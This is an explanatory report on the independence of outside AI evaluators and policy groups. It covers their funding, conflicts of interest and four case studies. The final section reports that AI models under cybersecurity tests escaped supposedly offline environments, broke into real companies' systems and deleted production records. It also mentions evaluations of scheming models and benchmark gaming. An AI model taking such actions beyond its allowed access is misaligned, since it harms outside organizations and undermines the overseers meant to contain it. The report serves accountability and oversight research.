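# Judging the independence of third-party AI risk evaluators and policy organizations

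## What does it mean for an AI evaluator or a policy organization to be independent?

In third-party assessment of artificial intelligence, people outside AI companies examine those companies and the models they build. Most of this work concerns frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Governments rely on it because, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out, regulators cannot directly observe what a model can do. They act instead on public test scores, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage.

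Third-party evaluators strongly influence how dangerous officials think a model is. Policy organizations, meaning think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups, advise the same officials on how to respond. Independence is the main reason to trust either group more than a company's account of itself.

### Who produces outside judgments

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on testing the safety of frontier models, concentrated in specialized nonprofits and government institutes. Among the nonprofits, METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce examines models' internal workings. Their findings appear in technical reports or in the system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and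 safeguards.

Commercial firms also sell evaluations. Irregular, a security company, evaluated the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, and that Anthropic then joined with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice.

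State institutes evaluate AI systems for governments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems that developers then fixed. University groups mostly build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring many models; Stanford's HELM is a well-known one.

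Think tanks and advocacy groups produce reports, draft rules, polls and testimony, but they are not clearly separate from the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has authors at evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) and at policy institutes such as GovAI and the Foundation for American Innovation. It recommends that governments write audits into their purchasing rules and create a body to supervise auditors. This may well be good advice, but some of its authors work for organizations that would do the auditing.

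The UK institute repeats its tests so that ministers can track how AI capabilities grow, and it has begun to define thresholds that should trigger action. Legislators have also started to give outside findings legal weight. Kalkar and colleagues list a July 2026 Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028, and a Connecticut pilot in which a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

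### Parties, evaluations, audits and recommendations

The terms for outside evaluators come from auditing, and writers on AI use them inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) sets out a convention in which a first-party audit is a company's examination of its own products. A second-party audit is conducted by a contractual partner, such as a public agency buying the system, or by someone that partner hires. A third-party audit is conducted by an ostensibly independent body that takes on the specific task of auditing, usually against an existing standard.

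Other works classify evaluators differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls a firm under contract to the developer a second party and reserves "third party" for those with no contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm "external" and reserves "third-party" for examiners the company did not hire, including regulators and journalists. *AI auditing* (2024) calls any auditor with a contract "internal". A testing firm that OpenAI pays to probe a model is therefore a third party, a second party, an external auditor or an internal one, depending on the paper.

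Much AI policy writing, including that of Brundage and colleagues, uses "third party" for any examiner outside the company, paid or unpaid. Calling an examiner a third party in this sense doesn't establish who pays it, who chose it or who can block publication.

The kind of work an examiner does matters as much as its institutional position. An evaluation measures or describes some property of a model or a company. An audit checks a claim, or checks conduct against a standard, and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) holds that an effective external audit must reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people can act on it. A policy recommendation is an argument for a course of action.

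Suppose testers evaluate a model on a hundred hacking tasks and it completes sixty. If the company has promised not to release any model that completes more than fifty, an auditor can check whether it kept the promise. A think tank might recommend that the law set the limit at thirty. Testing alone can't determine what the limit should be, because that also depends on how much risk people will accept for a given benefit.

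Most outside work on frontier models is still evaluation. In an early statement, the AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for anyone to certify a system as safe. Another reason, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that companies have made few claims specific enough for an outsider to verify.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also known as independence in fact, is the state of mind of an examiner who reaches a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the examiner's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had been compromised. This imagined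 third party need not be an accountant, but understands the subject and weighs every relevant fact that the examiner knows or could reasonably be expected to know.

Being independent and appearing independent can differ. An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company may still judge its models honestly, and one with no ties to anybody may have decided on the answer before the test began. Appearance matters in practice because officials cannot inspect an evaluator's state of mind, but they can ask about shares, contracts and former jobs. This is also why a conflict of interest (a tie that gives someone a reason to prefer one finding over another) counts as a conflict whether or not it changes the finding, and why disclosing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

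The code also treats independence as a matter of degree. An accountant must identify threats to it and judge whether each is at an acceptable level. If one is not, the accountant must remove its cause, apply a safeguard or decline the work. For AI evaluators, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a minimum: full editorial control, disclosure and management of conflicts, no significant commercial ties to the developer and no payment that depends on the result. The word "significant" is open to interpretation, and a strict reading would rule out any firm that earns much of its income from the developers it tests.

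### Five channels of influence

Influence can reach an evaluator or a policy organization through money, repeat business, access, people and convictions. The examples below are invented. The last column gives the nearest category in the accountants' code.

| Channel | Example | Nearest IESBA category |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A lead tester owns shares in the company whose model she is testing. | Self-interest threat |
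| Repeat business | A testing firm goes easy on a client that will choose next year's tester. | Self-interest and intimidation threats |
| Access | An unpaid nonprofit softens a criticism for fear of losing early access to the next model. | Intimidation threat |
| People | A reviewer assesses safeguards that former colleagues designed, or that he designed himself before changing jobs. | Familiarity and self-review threats |
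| Convictions | A researcher who is sure that AI will, or will not, cause a catastrophe reads an ambiguous result as confirmation. | No threat category; the code lists confirmation bias separately |

Paying an auditor a flat fee, whatever the result, removes the direct financial reward for a favorable finding. Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient, since the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on such a finding. Concern about access can influence evaluators even when they are unpaid. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that legal risk, real or perceived, can also lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

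Convictions fit the accountants' scheme worst. The code's "advocacy threat" concerns an accountant who promotes a client's position too hard, whereas a think tank's convictions are usually its own. Convictions are also the hardest to check, because nobody files a declaration of beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, and similar schools of thought about AI risk, which could produce an ideological monoculture. Kalkar and colleagues would allow evaluators to have opinions, but say neutrality requires that an evaluator's values not decide the finding in advance. They concede that nobody yet has a good way to gauge political or ideological conflicts.

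### Where influence enters

A finding can be biased even if every statement in it is true, because someone has to choose the question, the method, what to publish and how to phrase it. This applies, for example, to a test of whether a new model makes cyberattacks easier.

Choosing what question to ask is the earliest step in an evaluation, and the one where influence is hardest to see. Testers can ask whether a model breaks into a system unaided or whether it helps an inexperienced attacker do so, and the same model may look harmless on the first question and alarming on the second. Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess. They also describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated in Congress, under which government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, defined as an event that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion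 in damage. Evaluation built around such a threshold leaves out more common harms, even when the evaluator is honest. Still, a narrow question does not prove capture. The AI Security Institute also concentrates on severe risks, because the potential harm is greatest there and because governments have national security expertise that others lack. Kalkar and colleagues may also have an interest in what gets tested, since they work at evaluation organizations and want more testing of AI in everyday use.

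Users can get more out of a model with better prompts, extra training or added software tools, so a tester who spends two days trying to draw out its abilities will tend to find less than one who spends two months. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behavior found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A limited test of dangerous abilities therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is. Such tests are common because evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

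Independence also depends on who decides what is published. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that often limit disclosure, and system cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. Readers who see only favorable reports therefore cannot tell whether unfavorable ones were withheld.

The last consideration is how findings are worded. Brundage and colleagues offer an example sentence for a basic audit, in which the auditors, after three weeks with ordinary query access, "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The wording is careful, since "reliably" and "novel" both limit the claim. They explain that an audit at this level would miss abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out, and anything the company deliberately concealed. A company could shorten the sentence to "independent testers found no evidence of cyber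 risk", while a campaign group could write of the same audit that the testers were unable to rule such a risk out.

Policy organizations face the same four choices. Fathom, which has proposed a marketplace of independent bodies to verify AI systems, also published a poll in which 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Fathom chose the questions for a poll about a policy it favors, though the poll may still be sound. Approval of the idea also does not show whether people would prefer it to a government inspector.

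### Independent, competent and right

Independence is about an evaluator's ties and motives, competence is about its skill, and accuracy is about whether a particular finding is correct. IESBA treats objectivity and professional competence as separate principles. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish proof that someone can apply a method properly from proof that the method supports the claim. Even a skilled tester with no conflicts of interest can produce an inaccurate finding if the test is invalid.

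The UK's AI Security Institute is a state body that chooses which risks to examine, but it wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the upper limit of what a motivated attacker might get from a model. It also recognized that a model looks more capable than it is if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so it uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

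Evaluators commonly hide their test questions to stop developers from training to the test. This is a sensible safeguard, but it can make some scores less accurate. When Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which evaluators hide their questions, scores moved closer to users' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The simulation is stylized, so it shows how such an error could arise, but not how often one does.

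Independence can also make an evaluation less accurate. Auditors without a contract typically struggle to get the information they need, according to *AI auditing*, while a company's own staff, who are the least independent, have the most access and computing power. Requiring independence can also exclude experts, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies or hold their shares. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls a blanket ban on anyone with past connections impractical and undesirable.

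An evaluator's skill in one subject does not carry over to another. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) records a remark by Lama Ahmad, who worked on outside testing at OpenAI, that the field had no clear framework for which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. The areas matter because a team that is credible on hacking may know very little about biological viruses.

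## Who pays for outside evaluations of AI models?

Money is the easiest of the five channels for an outsider to trace, because many evaluators name their donors and some state the amounts. Most funding comes from philanthropists, governments and AI companies, and one evaluator may receive money from all three.

### What system cards show about funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies who ran each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, and who funds those organizations. Developers ran 68 percent of the evaluations internally. Others ran the remaining evaluations, about 166 in total or roughly two per system card.

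The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports this work, and the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Chance alone would produce some clustering. If twenty grants were spread at random among ten funders, each funder would make two on average, but at least one would usually make four or more.

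A funding pattern that isn't due to chance can still have an innocent explanation. If only a few foundations care about catastrophic risks from AI, they will fund most of the organizations that test for those risks.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It doesn't identify testers whom system cards leave unnamed, and it omits evaluations that no system card mentions. Undisclosed payments from developers would make developer funding more common than it appears. They could raise or lower the concentration figure, depending on whether they came from funders already on the map or new ones. The 68 percent figure is also based on the number of evaluations, so a quick benchmark run counts as much as a month of expert testing.

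### Donations, free tokens and investors

METR relies on donations. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. METR's first funding on an institutional scale, announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), was roughly $17 million, about a quarter as much. Donors may fulfill commitments over several years, so the $71 million is not a measure of annual income.

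METR takes no money from AI companies. Its donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. METR's public donor list doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any one donor.

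METR also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, a rule repeated in its *Why donate?*. In an earlier fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

AI companies do support METR in kind, by giving it what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and companies charge for the use of their models by the token. An evaluator without free tokens would have to raise money to buy them, so they partly serve the purpose of a grant. They are easy to overlook because they do not appear as a sum in a list of donors. In its fundraising appeal, METR named free model access as an example of a conflicting incentive.

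There is still a good case for taking the tokens. Paying full price would pass donors' money to the company being evaluated, and an evaluator that can afford fewer test runs is more likely to miss something. But the company can stop supplying the tokens. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls while the grant lasts, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By that standard, METR controls the money that pays its staff but only partly controls the tokens it uses for tests.

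The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) accepts gifts that METR would refuse. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded the think tank to promote outside audits. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of operations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies" among the donors and says no donor provides a majority of the funding. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also offered AVERI credits for using their models.

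Brundage told Kahn that the donors from frontier companies "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That is plausible, since employees who give money to a watchdog may be among their company's sharpest critics. But they may also own its shares, and it is unclear from the phrase "non-executive employees" how much they have at stake. METR's ban means it does not have to judge each donor's motives, but it also excludes some well-informed supporters.

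Some of AVERI's other donors would benefit from more audits, including Fathom, which has proposed a marketplace of verifiers. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer, writes standards for AI and, according to Brundage, values audits as a way to check compliance with them. AVERI runs pilot audits but does not plan to make a business of auditing. These ties therefore matter more for its policy advice, which favors wider auditing, than for any particular test result.

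Apollo Research has moved furthest from the donation model. It tests whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its early funding included a grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised a first round of investment led by the venture capital firm 50Y and set up a team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and some of its research.

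Apollo attributed the change to "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, which it did not expect to meet at scale as a nonprofit. This suggests paying clients, but Apollo named no clients and gave no revenue figures in the announcement. Through its new product business, Apollo intends to offer monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, including some that develop the models it evaluates. As a safeguard, Apollo reserves a minority of its board seats (one of three, or two if the board grows to six) for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first.

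Outside evaluations cost enough that it matters who pays for them. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI that involves six evaluators over four months, or two person-years of work if all six work on it full-time. AVERI's budget is about $460,000 per employee per year, including overheads. At that rate, the pilot would cost over $900,000, excluding computing.

### Adding up Epoch AI's donations

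Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds and runs benchmarks. Unlike METR, it publishes the size of most of its large gifts. Epoch AI's *Funders* page covers donations of $70,000 or more, and adding up every gift with a stated amount, from June 2022 to October 2026, gives these totals:

| Donor | Sum of listed donations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
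| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

Coefficient Giving made nine grants. The latest, $22.7 million in October 2026, accounts for 45 percent of all the money in the table. Without the October 2026 gifts, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 93 percent. About $3.4 million of its money was for specific purposes (computing, a tracker of data centers and improvements to a benchmark), and the rest was general support.

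The 96 percent is a share of listed donations, not of income. The list gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences or for any of Epoch's contracts. Those contracts include model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic and several pieces of work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may also leave out contracts worth less than $30,000.

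Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's income would fall to 80 percent if Epoch had about $9.8 million in unlisted income, and to half if it had about $46 million. Coefficient Giving is therefore almost certainly Epoch's main funder, but readers cannot tell from the page whether AI companies supply 1 percent of Epoch's income or 15 percent.

A contract worth only 3 percent of an organization's income could still be important to the people doing the work, because it might pay most of one team's salaries. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and it puts any profit back into its mission, mainly by subsidizing its public research. Some of that research may therefore depend on fees from the companies Epoch studies.

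Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, because a group that studies AI will have more to do if AI booms. But it also gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures, which accountants would class as a self-interest threat. Epoch does not state which shares it holds or how much they are worth, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the threat is.

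Epoch tries to limit these pressures with a policy of editorial independence. Before accepting a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The policy protects what Epoch writes, but a client can still influence which subjects Epoch studies. Some work also stays private, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics. The contracts are not public, so outsiders have to rely on Epoch's own account of how the policy operates.

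### What funder concentration does and does not imply

Concentrated funding does not show that the funder shapes the findings. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropy that sells no AI models, and most of its money for Epoch was general support, not tied to a particular study. A more varied set of funders could leave an evaluator less independent. If OpenAI paid Epoch another $20 million, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 96 to 68 percent, but Epoch would depend far more on a company whose models it tests.

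Concentrated funding leaves an organization exposed to a single funder's decision. Without the October grant from Coefficient Giving, Epoch's listed donations for 2026 would have been $4.0 million instead of $26.7 million. An organization in that position has a strong reason to keep its main funder's confidence, even if the funder never asks for anything.

A dominant funder also affects which questions researchers ask. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy argued that capability-based AI governance relies on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations of AI capabilities were not on track to play their expected role. Grantees could accept that view and still report whatever they found. But people who need grants will tend to build the kinds of tests funders ask for, and other subjects may get less attention.

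*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found that general capability evaluations were widespread, while assessments of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labor practices were uneven. Funders' priorities may partly explain this, and so may developers' commercial interest in measuring capabilities, since developers run most evaluations themselves.

Agreement between organizations can be weaker evidence when they share a funder. Coefficient Giving funds both Epoch and AVERI and, under its old name, helped start Apollo. If organizations with a common funder report the same score for a model on a fixed test, their agreement is still good evidence, because others with access can repeat the test. If they agree that one risk deserves more attention than another, their agreement is weaker evidence, since the funder may have chosen them partly for their shared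 outlook.

### Why short grants weaken evaluators

How long funding lasts also affects what evaluators can check. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force. The team was to build tests of whether AI models manipulate people, in time for the European AI Office's enforcement deadline in August. A grant like this can produce useful tests quickly, but the team may break up when it ends, while companies keep changing their models. METR, with longer-lasting support, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Reviewers who return to the same company can check whether it fixed the problems they found last time.

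Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, all of which ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a language benchmark, relied on credits from five sources, each with its own application. None of the projects had documented all three of dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with the team and the mandate but no documented computing power of its own. The paper concludes that project funding can support good individual evaluations but is poorly suited to the standing capacity that oversight needs, such as the ability to retest a model after each update.

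The evidence for this is suggestive. Every project had temporary resources, so the study has no permanently funded group for comparison and cannot show that longer grants would have built lasting institutions. Short-term funding also did not prevent an individual project from being independent. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, tested speech recognition with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, and Adan and colleagues rated its independence as high.

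Short-term funding also makes it harder to keep staff. METR wrote that it competes directly with frontier AI companies for researchers, and that its fundraising limits whom it can hire. An evaluator that can promise only six months of work is at a greater disadvantage. As its grant runs out, the evaluator will also find it harder to turn down a contract from a company it might have to criticize.

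AI companies are an obvious source of steadier funding than philanthropy. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments. Illinois has taken a more direct approach by requiring yearly audits. The law, which AVERI endorsed, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the law as requiring each developer to "annually retain a third party", which appears to mean that the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor.

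## What goes wrong when the company under test is the customer?

When a company hires its own auditor, as the Illinois law appears to require, the arrangement is called auditee-pays. Four outside assessments in AI ran into trouble between 2021 and 2026 over their ties to the companies they examined, though they may not all show that money corrupts evaluation.

An evaluator can publish a biased result, hide a tie to the company or an incident, disclose either too late for anyone to act on it, or do the job badly. Each failure needs its own remedy. Publishing a contract will not secure a test network, for example, and a very skilled tester may still keep quiet about who is paying.

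### HireVue's narrow audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the software's use of facial analysis. HireVue later hired ORCAA, an auditing consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis and that ORCAA had found HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

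ORCAA had examined only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and wrote in Fast Company that it did not support a general conclusion about HireVue's products. The audit did not cover facial analysis or predictions of employees' performance, which had drawn much of the criticism. HireVue let people download the report only if they accepted restrictions on its use, so few readers of the announcement were likely to compare it with the report.

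HireVue, the client, was mainly at fault for how the audit was disclosed. It described ORCAA's limited audit as broad clearance, and its control over the report made that description hard to check. Nobody showed that ORCAA's findings were wrong. An auditor can protect itself by insisting on the right to publish its own summary, including a list of what it did not examine.

### OpenAI's undisclosed role in FrontierMath

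Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the 300 commissioned problems, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on December 20, in a revised version of its paper. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25 percent on the benchmark, where earlier models had solved less than 2 percent.

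Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported in January 2025 that six major contributors were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologized and said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

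Access to the answers is a concern because a model trained on them could score well without being good at mathematics. To guard against this, Epoch held out about 50 problems and kept their solutions from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the shared problems than on equally difficult held-out ones, it has probably seen the answers. But 50 problems are too few to detect small differences, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems will often score six percentage points too high or too low by chance. Epoch was also still preparing the held-out set when OpenAI announced its result, so the set could not confirm that score.

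When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and got a score of around 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had advertised. The gap is weak evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, probably with more computing power per question, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. OpenAI had also measured the 25 percent figure itself. If anything, the later test counts in Epoch's favor, because Epoch published a score less than half its client's.

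The case shows that Epoch disclosed late, which it admitted, but not that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch adjusted a score.

Epoch still works for OpenAI, but it now lists such work publicly. Epoch says its 2026 projects with OpenAI include an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related collection of open problems. Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI, had Epoch evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. Mathematicians asked to write problems can now look up these ties before agreeing.

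### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model. It relies on new models from developers, who depend on it for publicity. The site also lets developers test unreleased models privately.

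*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argued that private testing favored a few large companies. It found that Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score will be partly luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points. The top variant would then appear, on average, about 20 points better than it is.

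LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it had made the testing policy public a year earlier and that any developer could submit more variants. It said it publishes scores only for models that developers release, and does not let them simply report their best private result. It also rejected the assumption that the variants are equally good, since a developer may be choosing the one that people really prefer. These are fair points, and new votes after release should also reduce the effect of initial luck, so the size of any lasting advantage is uncertain. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which develops models that the site ranks, so the critics had an interest in the outcome too.

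A less disputed distortion had come to light earlier that month. Meta had entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which took second place. The publicly downloadable version came in around 32nd when LMArena ranked it, so anyone who chose it because of the earlier ranking was relying on a different version's score. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and it changed the policy.

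This is the only one of the four cases with a clearly misleading published result. The weakness was that LMArena let the developer choose which version to enter and did not check that it matched the version released. Fees for evaluation do not explain the result, because LMArena did not begin selling evaluations until September 2025.

LMArena has since become a company, raising $100 million in May 2025 at a $600 million valuation and $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led the first round, had also invested in Mistral, whose models the site ranks. These ties give LMArena more reason to keep large developers happy now, but they came too late to explain the events of April 2025.

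### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the US, is a purer example of the auditee-pays model because its customers include the companies whose models it tests. It began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it partners with leading AI developers. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) reports that it has raised $80 million from investors including Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures, and that it was valued at $450 million in 2025.

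Irregular builds simulated company networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. In 2026 it left some of these environments connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no internet access. Some models then broke into the systems of real organizations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and eventually Google confirmed that this had happened with their models.

The companies' own accounts, chiefly Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI (2026), together with press reports, give the following sequence:

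| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, involving an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews its test records and finds three incidents, the earliest from April |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
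| July 30 | Anthropic discloses its incidents publicly |
| August 4 | OpenAI discloses an incident |
| August 6 | Meta discloses an incident |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident, which it discloses in September |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran that environment itself and describes the two incidents as separate, but The Next Web counts the breach among Irregular's failures.

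In the incident Anthropic considered the most serious of its first three, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of an outside company's production data. In its September follow-up, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. Neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

These events are strong evidence of poor competence. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping a test offline is a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Nobody noticed the fault for about six months after the January incident, and a client found it before Irregular did. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the testing firm Gray Swan, was more sympathetic, suggesting that even a tester that followed every best practice would probably need new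 ones. Fredrikson knows the work well, but developers might judge his own business by the same standard.

Irregular bears only part of the blame. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that both could have checked the connections and read the records more carefully. According to a source in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Irregular and the AI companies were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that Irregular accepted part of the responsibility and pointed to its customers' software setup as well as its own error. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that the relevant contract terms are not public. Without them, outsiders cannot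 tell who had agreed to check the connection.

### How Irregular's clients shaped what the public learned

In its first public statement, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Irregular thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency". A week later, when three clients had come forward, a reporter asked whether there were others, and Irregular replied that it could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer, but readers could not tell whether Google was affected.

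Irregular probably did know. After Google's confirmation in September, an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the company had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Google therefore had about seven weeks' notice before it confirmed the incidents, which it did only after a newspaper reported them.

The delay affected how people understood the events. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies losing control of four models is a story about what models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a story about managing a supplier. Separate announcements made the first story look more plausible. A government deciding whether to regulate models or the firms that test them needed to know early that the companies shared a supplier.

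In its August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it timed the report to follow public comments "from all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. Google had not yet commented, so either Irregular did not count Google as a relevant customer, its statement about timing was wrong, or it added that statement later. Whichever is true, Irregular openly let its clients' schedules determine when it spoke, which is the best evidence in the case that commercial ties influenced its conduct.

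Waiting has a reasonable defense. Security researchers often delay publication until the people affected have fixed the vulnerability, and an evaluator that names clients without permission may breach its contracts. Irregular also said that the affected parties had received notice and that it had fixed the known problems. But it could have said, without naming Google, that a fourth client was involved.

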